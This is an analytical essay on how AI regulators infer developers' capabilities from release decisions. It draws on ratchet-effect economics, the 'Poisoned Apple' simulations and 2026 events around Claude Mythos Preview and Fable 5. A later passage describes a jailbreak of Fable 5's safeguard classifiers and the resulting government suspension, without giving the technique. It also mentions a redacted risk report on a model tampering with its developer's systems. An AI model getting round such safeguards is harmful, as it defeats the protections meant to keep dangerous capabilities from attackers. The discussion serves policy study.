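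The informed player can always reach its benchmark in some equilibrium, but the uninformed player sometimes cannot. For any imperfect clue the uninformed player might have, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct a pair of games in which it falls short in every equilibrium, even after unlimited play. It would have to act differently in the two games to reach its benchmark. But the informed player prefers how the uninformed player acts in one of them, so it would always behave as if that game were the real one.

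In one equilibrium of a variant of this construction, the uninformed player learns which game it is playing but still gets less than its benchmark. If its algorithm had fully used that information, the informed player would have chosen a different algorithm and concealed which game it was. Similarly, a regulator might find that developers are open with it only because it does little with what they reveal.

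Outside evidence can remove this limit. If the uninformed player receives signals that become accurate over time and do not depend on its opponent's moves, it can reach its benchmark in some equilibrium. Evidence that only narrows the uncertainty is not always enough. A regulator therefore has reason to prefer its own tests and inspections to a longer record of release decisions, even where both would lead to the same belief.

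The informed player's advantage also depends on it being fully informed. When neither player knows the game, the one that starts with worse information can end up ahead because it may learn faster from play. Developers sometimes misjudge their own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator that sees incidents across the industry could therefore understand some dangers before any one company does.

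How much a regulator can learn also depends on how far ahead the developer looks. Okumura (2026), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, studies a platform that sells to a firm with a fixed, private valuation. Suppose an advertiser values a slot at either 0.2 or 0.4 and uses a standard learning algorithm to bid. The platform charges 0.3 for a while. The algorithm learns to buy if the value is 0.4 and to decline if it is 0.2, so the platform can infer the value and then charge just under it. Okumura shows that a broad class of common algorithms reveals the firm's information in this way. His remedy is an algorithm that checks whether the terms are shifting in response to its own behaviour and, if they are, permanently stops trading.

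A regulator could try the platform's method by varying its licence conditions and watching which systems a developer releases under each. A company that reacted only to the current conditions would soon reveal how much its systems are worth to it, but a company that could credibly threaten to keep all its systems in-house might not have to reveal this.

### How a ban stops the learning

A regulator can also cut off its own evidence by barring a developer from releasing anything. Suppose it does this once its belief that the developer is strong reaches one half. With a prior of 0.3, 30 out of 100 developers are strong and 70 are ordinary. If the regulator's beliefs are right on average, at least half of the developers it bars will be strong on average. So even if it eventually bars all 30 strong developers, it will bar at most 30 ordinary ones on average. The probability that it wrongly bars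 an ordinary developer is therefore at most 30/70, or about 0.43.

With release probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the actual figure is a little under 0.3. It is below the limit because the regulator's belief tends to jump past one half. Two releases in a row, for example, raise that belief from 0.30 to 0.63.

A ban forces both strong and ordinary developers to withhold every system, so the regulator's belief stays where it was on the day of the ban. A wrongly barred developer therefore cannot show the mistake through its release decisions, however long the ban lasts.

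A higher threshold produces fewer wrongful bans but leaves strong developers free for longer:

| Belief that triggers a ban | Greatest chance of barring an ordinary developer | Decisions before a strong developer reaches it, on average evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 6.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 11.3 |

The choice between these rows depends on how much harm a strong developer can do in the meantime. But a regulator that keeps gathering some evidence during a ban, by testing the system itself or allowing a trial with selected users, can set a low threshold and correct its mistakes later.

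Regulators can also make the opposite mistake and stop watching a strong developer. Suppose an agency stops watching any developer once its estimated probability that the developer is strong falls to 0.05. If that estimate starts at 0.3, a strong developer has up to a 0.12 chance of being dropped. The agency won't correct this error either, unless something goes wrong in public.

### When capability changes

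The calculations above treat the developer's type as fixed, but AI developers keep training new systems. Suppose, as in the earlier example of test results going out of date, that ordinary developers become strong at a rate of 0.1 a month and stay strong. Even if the regulator learns for certain that a developer is ordinary today, the probability that the developer will be strong in six months is 0.45, which is close to even odds.

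after six months. The regulator did learn the whole truth, but half a year later it is back to something close to a coin toss.

Cripps and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their theorem. Since a fixed type eventually becomes known, they suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs some way to continually renew uncertainty about the type. In AI, technical progress renews that uncertainty. It then makes more sense to ask how far the regulator's belief lags behind the truth than whether the regulator will learn the truth in the end.

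Inspections that reveal the type exactly, but only at intervals, give a simple measure of the lag. At the same rate of 0.1 a month:

| Months between inspections | Chance that an ordinary developer turns strong before the next one | Average delay before the regulator finds out, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 7.2 |

A regulator that relies on release decisions alone does worse. Suppose a developer makes one decision every three months, releasing with probability 0.8 if it is currently strong and 0.4 if it is ordinary, so a hold is evidence that it is ordinary. Between decisions, the regulator's probability that the developer is strong rises, because an ordinary developer may have become strong. Even if the developer holds every time, this probability never settles below 0.17, and it climbs back to 0.39 before each new decision.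 If the developer's type were fixed, the same run of holds would bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero. The eleven decisions that the regulator needed earlier would now take nearly three years, and an ordinary developer has a 0.96 probability of becoming strong in that time.

Even a lasting capability can stop mattering if defences improve or rivals publish systems that do the same thing. Restricting one company then no longer protects anyone. A regulator that has classed a developer as strong therefore also needs to check from time to time whether the capability it was worried about is still dangerous.

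## How the regulator's reaction changes what is released

A developer has a reason to look ordinary if it expects stricter rules once its regulator knows it is strong. Factory workers on piece rates have long faced a similar choice, because management may raise the standard if they produce far more than it requires. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive. Economists call this the *ratchet effect* because the demands on a productive worker, like a ratchet, move in only one direction.

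### Why productive firms hide

*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies the effect in a planned economy. A firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, but the planner knows only the probabilities. The planner pays the firm a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit it produces, then uses the first year's output to set new terms for the second. If that output shows that the firm is highly productive, the new terms leave it no surplus. A productive firm can avoid this by producing as little as an unproductive one in the first year. It loses some bonus income, but the planner remains unsure and has to offer better terms in the second year.

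In an earlier version of the paper, Freixas and colleagues (1983) find three possible outcomes. If firms lose little enough by hiding, every productive firm hides, and the planner learns nothing even though it knows they would all hide. If a firm would lose more by hiding than it could gain from completely deceiving the planner, no firm hides. In between, productive firms hide with a probability that leaves them indifferent to whether they hide. The planner can influence the outcome through the bonus, because a firm that holds back output gives up more when each unit pays more. In their worked case, doubling the bonus quadruples what a firm loses by hiding.

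None of this would happen if the planner could promise in advance to ignore what it learned. Laffont and Tirole explain why a regulator often can't. One administration cannot bind the next, and nobody can write a contract about a new technology that is too costly or impossible to describe in advance. Both reasons apply to AI. An official who promised today not to tighten the rules on companies that reveal dangerous capabilities could not speak for a successor, and would not know which capabilities the promise covered. (A later section considers how a regulator might bind itself anyway.)

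### A developer that hides its best system

These published models concern firms that a government pays. The following example uses invented numbers to apply the same reasoning to an AI developer that sells to the public.

In each of two periods, a strong developer can release its full system and earn 10, or release a weakened version that looks like an ordinary developer's system and earn 6. An ordinary developer can release only an ordinary system. Rules take time to write, so the regulator can respond to a release only in the next period. If it believes the developer is more likely than not to be strong, it imposes rules that cost the developer 5.

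The developer's *discount factor*, δ, is how much a payoff of 1 next period is worth to it today. An impatient developer, or one that doubts it will still be in business, has a low discount factor.

| Strong developer's plan | This period | Next period | Total if δ = 0.9 | Total if δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the full system now | 10 | 5 | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| Release the weakened version now and the full system later | 6 | 10 | 15 | 13 |

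Hiding is the better plan when

6 + 10δ > 10 + 5δ, so δ > 0.8.

If the developer hides, it gives up 4 now to avoid losing 5 later, which is worthwhile only if it cares enough about the future.

Suppose the prior is 0.3 and the developer is patient enough to hide. Strong and ordinary developers then make releases that look the same, so the regulator's belief stays at 0.3 and it imposes no rules. In the last period the strong developer has nothing left to protect, so it releases its full system, and the regulator learns that the developer is strong too late to act on it.

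Adding more periods does not help the regulator. If the rules are permanent once imposed, delaying the full release by one period always lowers the developer's payoff by 4 now and raises it by 5 a period later. A developer with a discount factor δ > 0.8 therefore still hides until the final period, or forever if there is none. If δ = 0.9, weakened releases forever are worth 60 to it today, while a full release now followed by permanent rules is worth 55.

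The rules in this example keep the better system from customers in every period but the last, even though the regulator never restricts anyone. An outsider who sees no restrictions might conclude that the rules have no effect. The rules also don't stop staff from using the full system inside the company.

A more suspicious regulator learns more. If its prior probability that a developer is strong is 0.6, strong developers can't all hide, because the regulator would then impose rules on everyone and hiding would gain them nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, 40 of every 60 strong developers hide in equilibrium and the other 20 release their full systems. The 40 that hide are mixed with 40 ordinary developers, so the regulator thinks each developer in this group is equally likely to be strong or ordinary. It imposes rules on one in nine of them, which makes hiding worth 14.5, the same as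 a full release. The regulator identifies a third of the strong developers, but some ordinary developers are subject to rules meant for strong ones.

Harsher rules also give a strong developer more reason to hide. If the rules reduce its payoff by 8 instead of 5, it hides when its discount factor exceeds 0.5. If they reduce its payoff by less than 4, it never hides. A regulator that threatens harsh treatment may therefore identify fewer strong developers than one that threatens mild treatment, and it can't apply harsh rules to developers it hasn't identified.

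Rapid technical change weakens the ratchet effect, because a developer has less reason to hide a capability that will soon stop mattering. Suppose there is a 0.25 probability that rivals will have published equivalent systems by the next period, in which case the regulator no longer imposes rules. The developer then loses 3.75 on average by revealing its capability, less than the 4 it would give up by hiding it, so even a perfectly patient developer releases its full system.

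### Why the regulator can't simply pay for the truth

A regulator could try to compensate strong developers for revealing themselves. Laffont and Tirole show why this is difficult. In their model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The project's cost depends on the firm's efficiency, which is the same in both periods, and on its manager's effort. The regulator sees only the cost. Once it knows exactly how efficient the firm is, it offers terms that leave the firm no profit.

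An efficient firm will reveal itself only if the first-period terms make up for the profit it will lose in the second period by doing so. But generous terms also attract inefficient firms. Suppose the terms meant for efficient firms are worth 5 to them, and an inefficient firm could meet the same cost target with extra effort that costs it 3. It would gain 2 by taking those terms and nothing by taking the terms meant for it. The regulator would then mistake it for an efficient firm and offer it second-period terms on which it would lose money, but it could quit instead of accepting them. So the regulator has to stop efficient firms from posing as inefficient ones while also stopping inefficient firms from taking the generous terms and then quitting.

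With two very different types of firm, the regulator may be able to tell them apart by setting a cost target that an inefficient firm would find too expensive to meet. With many similar types, this becomes very costly. Suppose the manager's disutility from effort is half the square of that effort, the ideal effort lowers the project's cost by 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose also that there are eleven possible types of firm, each with an underlying cost 0.01 higher than the one before. To make each firm reveal its type, the regulator must set targets about 0.9 apart for neighbouring types. The targets then span about 9, although the underlying costs span only 0.1.

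Laffont and Tirole prove that if a firm's efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period terms can make every type reveal itself. A firm that imitates a slightly less efficient one loses almost nothing in the first period and gains a noticeable profit in the second. Full separation was possible in Spence's job market because a worker whom employers took for slightly less able was paid less, whereas here the firm gains when the regulator underrates it. If the regulator overrates the firm, the firm can quit and lose nothing, so it has no reason to correct the regulator.

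AI capability also varies by degrees, so examples with only a strong and an ordinary developer make full separation look easier than it is. A developer near the top of the range may try to look slightly less capable than it is, rather than harmless, for instance by leaving out one tool or stopping its published tests a little early.

Laffont and Tirole also find that when the regulator is already fairly sure how efficient the firm is, it does best to forgo most of what it could learn about the firm and set the same target for nearly every type. The most efficient firms then put in little effort in the first period, while the least efficient work harder than would be ideal. An AI regulator that believes the leading companies are about equally capable might similarly do better with one standard than with terms that depend on what each company reveals.

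If a government compensated companies for holding back dangerous systems, an ordinary developer could claim that its mediocre system was too dangerous to release, take the money, and withdraw from the scheme before close supervision began. This is tempting because the developer can pass for a stronger one by withholding its system, whereas outsiders would find that the capability was missing after a full release. Rewarding only capabilities that outsiders have confirmed avoids this problem, although it also rewards companies for building dangerous systems.

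### Evidence from the laboratory

The ratchet effect also appears in experiments with real people. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010) modelled workers on performance pay who know more than their employers do, then had people play out the situation in an experiment. Without competition, ratchet effects were substantial, with workers restricting output because they expected high output to bring higher requirements or lower pay. Introducing labour market competition nearly eliminated the effect, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers.

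Competition plausibly weakens the ratchet effect in two ways. An employer that cuts a productive worker's pay may lose her to another employer, and a worker who holds back may lose her place to one who doesn't. An AI regulator has no competitor in its own country, so a developer it treats harshly would have to move abroad to get a different regulator. If moving were easy, the regulator would have to be more lenient with companies that revealed strong capabilities, which would weaken both the ratchet effect and the rules.

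The experiment supports the claim that people hide ability from someone who will use it against them. It is weaker evidence that competition between AI companies will stop them from hiding their capabilities, because they compete mostly for customers and investors rather than for anything the regulator gives out.

### What pushes developers to release

Laffont and Tirole contrast their firm with a worker in a competitive labour market, whose pay depends on past performance. The worker tries to prove that he is productive, while the firm may try to prove that it is unproductive. An AI developer is in both positions because it sells in a market and answers to a regulator.

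In the worked example, fairly small commercial pressures are enough to end the hiding:

- *Investors.* If investors reward a demonstration of strength with an extra 1 in the first period, hiding costs 5 instead of 4. No discount factor below 1 then makes it worthwhile.
- *Rivals.* A rival's better product could reduce what the weakened version earns from 6 to 5, with the same result.
- *Leaks.* If word of the full system reaches the regulator with probability λ before the next period, the developer hides only if δ(1 − λ) > 0.8. At a discount factor of 0.9, a 12% chance of a leak is enough to make it release.

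Staff add to the risk of leaks, because they change jobs and like to talk about what they have built.

Other commercial interests favour hiding. If exclusive internal use of the full system is worth an extra 1 in the first period, the weakened release yields 7 in total and the developer hides at any discount factor above 0.6. If it is worth an extra 4 or more, the developer has no reason to release the full system in that period, even without a regulator. A regulator that sees only the weakened version can't tell whether the developer is avoiding rules or protecting an advantage over its rivals.

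### What AI researchers expect

Interviews with AI researchers give some evidence of how these pressures balance. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. One topic was whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave mixed answers, including three who thought it would vary by company.

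Field and colleagues counted how many interviews contained each argument:

| Reason to keep the models internal | Interviews | Reason to release them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and fear of copying | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
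| | | Outside customers can put the models to more valuable uses | 4 |
| | | Secrets will get out anyway | 3 |

One former researcher at a leading AI company suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would cost $1,000,000 in salaries. A startup founder argued, however, that people overrate the chance of secrecy, because companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need to show investors revenue growth.

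Some participants expected government to push companies towards release, which is the reverse of the ratchet effect. One predicted that the FBI would raid a company that tried to keep such a model to itself. Others imagined slower processes, such as evaluations and mandatory access for government agencies. If developers fear the regulator's reaction to secrecy more than its reaction to a strong model, they have less reason to hide the model.

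A doctoral student described almost exactly the choice in the worked example. He expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and use it to train cheaper models for sale, because the large one would be too expensive to serve profitably and competitors could use its answers to copy it. If he is right, a weakened release is normal business, and a regulator can't infer from it whether the developer fears regulation.

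Two participants treated a company's decision to keep its models internal as a milestone toward automated AI research. A regulator would like to draw the same inference when a developer withholds a model, but some of the reasons for withholding in the table also apply to ordinary developers, which weakens the inference.

The interviews are better evidence of people's reasons than of how common their views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, not chosen at random, and 25 agreed to take part. They used an AI model, Claude, to classify each participant's position from the transcripts, and one author alone developed the list of reasons. The participants were also predicting what companies would do with a kind of model they believed did not yet exist.

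### When rivals are watching too

A public release informs the developer's rivals as well as the regulator. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* models developers racing to deploy a powerful and possibly unsafe technology. Each can improve its chances of winning by taking less care over safety, but a disaster would harm them all. The paper compares what happens when developers know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

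Learning about rivals' capabilities can reduce or intensify competition between developers. Developers that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing its lead. Developers that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when the race is highly decisive, and safer when it is less so.

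Suppose two developers are equally likely to be close or far apart in capability. In this example with invented numbers, the risk of disaster is 20% if they know they are close and 2% if they know they are far apart, so making the gap public gives an average risk of 11%. Developers who don't know the gap would take moderate risks. If the resulting risk of disaster is 8%, making the gap public makes the race more dangerous. If it is 14%, making the gap public makes the race safer.

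A regulator that makes strong developers reveal how capable they are may increase the danger it wants to measure, if the developers turn out to be close in capability and small leads matter a lot. It avoids this problem if it learns about capabilities without the developers' rivals learning about them too.

Rivals also affect what developers want to reveal. A developer with a long lead may gain by showing it, since a discouraged rival competes less. Showing a short lead is riskier, because the rival may respond by trying harder. An impressive release could therefore be meant to discourage competitors, while a modest one could come from a developer that is only just ahead.

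### Releases that change the rules

A developer may want to provoke the regulator's reaction rather than avoid it. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) study how a new model can lead a regulator to change the rules of a market even though nobody ends up using the model. They call this the *Poisoned Apple* effect.

In their set-up, two parties, Alice and Bob, each choose an AI model to bargain, trade or persuade on their behalf. A regulator sets the rules of the market, such as what information the parties have, whether they can exchange messages and how many rounds they get. The regulator aims to make the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible, taking into account which models the parties would choose under each set of rules.

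In one example, the regulator wants fairness. With four models available, the best rules give Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. If the regulator kept the old rules, she would use the new model and fairness would drop to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules that achieve 0.990. Under the new rules, neither party uses the fifth model, but Alice gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Alice gains from the release because the regulator changes the rules in response to how she would have used the model under the old ones.

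To find out how often this could happen, Shapira and colleagues used an existing collection of about 80,000 simulated games between 13 language models. They took every set of at least two models, added each missing model in turn, and calculated how the parties' choices and the regulator's best rules would change. This gave 53,079 comparisons for each type of game and each aim of the regulator.

Many releases helped one party and harmed the other. Depending on the game and the regulator's aim, up to about three in ten of these releases were Poisoned Apples, in which the regulator changed the rules and neither party used the new model. After 43% to 53% of all releases, the old rules were no longer the best. New models often improved efficiency when that was the regulator's aim, but they frequently made outcomes less fair when the aim was fairness.

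An obvious remedy is to let the regulator ban models as well as choose rules. In the simulations, the power to ban a single model made the effect more common:

| Game and regulator's aim | Poisoned Apple rate without bans | Rate with one ban allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, fairness | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Negotiation, fairness | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| Persuasion, efficiency | 18.3% | 35.7% |

The regulator may get a better score by banning a model other than the new one and changing the rules, so a release can shift its policy in more ways. The rate eventually falls as the regulator gains the power to ban more models, because fewer models are left that could threaten the outcome.

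These figures do not show that any company has manipulated a regulator in this way. Shapira and colleagues added models to the market one at a time and calculated the consequences, so nobody in the data decided to release a model in order to change the rules. The comparisons all reuse the same 13 models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and are well behind those of 2026, so the rates could be quite different for other models. The simulated regulator also knows exactly how every model would perform under every set of rules. A real regulator lacks this knowledge, so it might miss the threat or react to one that doesn't exist.

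The same mechanism could apply to rules about dangerous capabilities. For example, one company might sell mainly to large firms whose identity it checks, while its rival sells to anyone. If the first company releases an expensive system that would be dangerous to sell to anonymous buyers, the regulator might require identity checks for all advanced systems. Even if hardly anyone buys the expensive system, the first company would gain customers from its rival because it already had checks in place.

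A strong developer in that position has no reason to hide its strength. In the earlier example, rules cost it 5 in the next period. If the same rules applied to its rivals and brought it new business worth 3, revealing its strength would cost it a net 2, less than the 4 it would give up by releasing a weakened version. The ratchet effect is therefore strongest when the regulator's rules single out the developer that revealed its strength. When the rules would apply to the whole industry, a regulator that sees a developer openly demonstrate a dangerous capability should also work out which companies would gain from them.

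## What release decisions from 2019 to 2026 revealed

A company usually gives a reason for its release decision, and testers, reporters or accidents provide further evidence. The models described so far mostly treat the developer's conduct as the regulator's only evidence, so real cases raise the question of how much outsiders learned from the decision itself and how much from other sources.

### Early delays

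In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable prose, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It then published larger versions in stages, and the full model in November. Outsiders could test the small version and read OpenAI's results, but they had to rely on the company's judgment of the danger, and OpenAI was itself unsure. OpenAI's paper *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) reported no strong evidence of misuse by the time the full model came out, so the delay was better evidence of OpenAI's caution than of a dangerous capability.

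A company can also release one system while holding back another. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to the company's own account, cited by Stix and colleagues. During that period, on 30 November 2022, it released ChatGPT, which ran on an earlier model. Anyone could test ChatGPT, but doing so could not reveal that OpenAI already had a better model.

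Anthropic's first Claude model is a similar case. Stix and colleagues cite an employee who told a reporter that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) confirms that Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public, but the comparison with ChatGPT rests on the employee's word. An outsider who saw a young company with no product in the summer of 2022 would more likely have concluded that it had no model good enough to sell.

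Stix and colleagues looked for other public evidence of internal use before release and found little. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a system that imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. Stix and colleagues call this delay commendably cautious because OpenAI used the time for safety research, so a long period of internal use does not necessarily mean that a company is hiding its capabilities. Meta used TestGen-LLM to write software tests for Instagram and Facebook, which outsiders know from an academic paper. In all these cases, people inside the company supplied the information, mostly afterwards, so a regulator could not have used it at the time.

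### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to find and repair software flaws under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in the system card, a report on the model's tests and safety, that it was not making the model generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities. The card was 244 pages long and, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling commercially.

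The restriction alone supports only a weak conclusion, since a shortage of chips or a fear of copying could also explain it. Anthropic's choice of partners is a further clue, since a company merely short of chips has no particular reason to favour organisations that defend software. But the partners included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which a company rationing its chips might have favoured anyway.

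Outside users provided stronger evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, roughly ten times as many as with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. *The Oracle's Gambit* cites both results. Part of Mozilla's increase may have come from searching harder with the new model. Even so, a company that restricted an ordinary model to impress investors could not have arranged for its partners to find hundreds of real flaws.

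Anthropic still chose what to publish, and it removed some passages from the public version of a separate report on the risk that the model might tamper with the company's own systems or decisions. It showed the removed passages to technical staff, promised to show them to some external reviewers, and asked both groups whether the redactions were appropriate. This partly addresses the problem of selective disclosure, because readers who cannot see the passages can at least learn whether someone who has seen them objects.

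The system card also disclosed that Anthropic had made an early version available to its staff on 24 February, at least five weeks before the announcement. A regulator that watched only releases would have believed throughout March that Opus 4.6 was the company's best system.

A developer has a reason to hide its models' capabilities if it expects regulators to treat it strictly once they know about them, yet Anthropic publicised an alarming capability. It may have had little choice, since it could hardly ask dozens of organisations to repair their software without telling them why. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and strong models appeal to investors. Nothing published shows how much either consideration mattered.

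### A head start for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* gives a reason for restricting a model that would apply even if no regulator were watching. Software makers and attackers can use the same model to find the same flaw. The attacker only has to write a working exploit, while the software maker has to write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for customers to install it. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker tends to finish first. A developer can correct this by giving the model to defenders before everyone else.

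The paper describes each step by the probability of completing it in one week. For Mythos Preview, the probability is 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a repair and 0.37 for testing it. A step with a weekly probability of 0.31 takes 1/0.31, or 3.2 weeks, on average. Shipping a tested repair takes one week. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these average times:

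| Models in use | Weeks until attacker has an exploit | Weeks until defender ships a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

The attacker's lead doubles from about one and a half weeks to three when both sides get the better model, but defenders move ahead when only they get it. These averages exclude attacks developed by studying a released patch to find the flaw it fixes. Such attacks matter because customers take about nine weeks to install a patch.

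The full model includes that route, and each side chooses what to work on. The developer chooses how long to keep the AI system from attackers, weighing the damage avoided against a penalty for each week of delay. When the two sides compete over two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under an immediate public release to 0.27.

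The figure of 168 days is much less certain than it looks. A single language model, GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly probabilities by playing five security experts. The researchers picked the cost of delay from a range because no public data exist. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start falls from 24 weeks to about 12. The researchers' model also leaves out competition between developers, which would raise the cost of waiting. The finding that some head start is worthwhile is more robust. It held in 95% of the trials that varied the estimated probabilities for Mythos Preview.

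This result helps explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but not why it didn't restrict earlier models. The same calculation favours a head start in 80% to 87% of trials for the earlier models it covers, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, yet their developers sold all three to the public straight away. Either those developers thought delay had greater drawbacks than the calculation assumes, or they saw less danger in those models. A regulator that accepts the second explanation can treat the restriction as evidence that Anthropic thought Mythos Preview unusually dangerous.

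### The launch and withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the next Mythos model with safeguards for general use. Less than three months earlier, the company had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of such a model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out. The release came much sooner than 168 days. But *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that a public release gives attackers the whole model, whereas Anthropic meant Fable 5's safeguards to keep attackers from using its hacking ability. Only trusted partners could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

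The main safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look harmful. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless too, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. Both measures annoyed customers. A company has little reason to annoy its customers over a model it considers harmless, so the safeguards were evidence of a dangerous capability, though Anthropic had already announced that capability in April.

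Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

This began with an outside test, in which Amazon researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary about it on 11 June. An official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the administration then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Tom's Hardware reported a similar account from the White House adviser David Sacks, who wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the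 model, and that Amodei had declined.

The order gave a broader reason. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Amodei, which mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. According to *They screwed us*, the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

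Anthropic disputed much of this. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had ended the foreign organisation's access without any threat and had not refused to resolve the jailbreak issue. Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a *universal* jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities). The company argued that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no advanced model could be released, because nobody knows how to prevent all narrow jailbreaks.

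Outsiders had few ways to settle these disputes. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover access to a model over the internet. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. An official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

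### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main technical reply was that the jailbreak had revealed no capability that other models lacked. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that when it repeated Amazon's work with other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

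If these results are right, Amazon's demonstration provides almost no evidence about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Users could find easy flaws with a jailbreak that unlocked only routine tasks or with one that unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do, so the demonstration was about equally likely in either case.

By the same reasoning, the results for weaker models do not show that the jailbreak was harmless. To show that, someone would have to try the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do, and see it fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its post does not describe how hard anyone tried to elicit them. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The Center's judgment would be good independent evidence,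 but here the company under suspicion is the one reporting it.

The two sides may also have been answering different questions. Anthropic asked what an attacker gained from this jailbreak. The administration already believed that the underlying model was dangerous, and may have seen any gap in the safeguards as a warning of worse ones. Sacks described the jailbreak as a breach in the barrier between the consumer model and the full abilities of Mythos. On that view, the company's response to a reported gap mattered more than the flaws Amazon's researchers had found through it.

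### The settlement

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It promised to give government testers early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, and to assign staff to help the testers. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to set aside computing power for government research.

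The early access matters most for what a regulator can learn. If Anthropic keeps its promise, the government will see what its strongest models can do before their broad release, rather than having to infer this from whether the company releases them. But the commitment describes testing before a release and does not mention models Anthropic never intends to release. Bove calls the settlement a fragile truce and suggests Anthropic also wanted peace with the government before its share sale.

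### What developers may have learned

No company has published its reasoning, so any account of the lessons developers drew from June is conjecture. The facts support several conflicting lessons.

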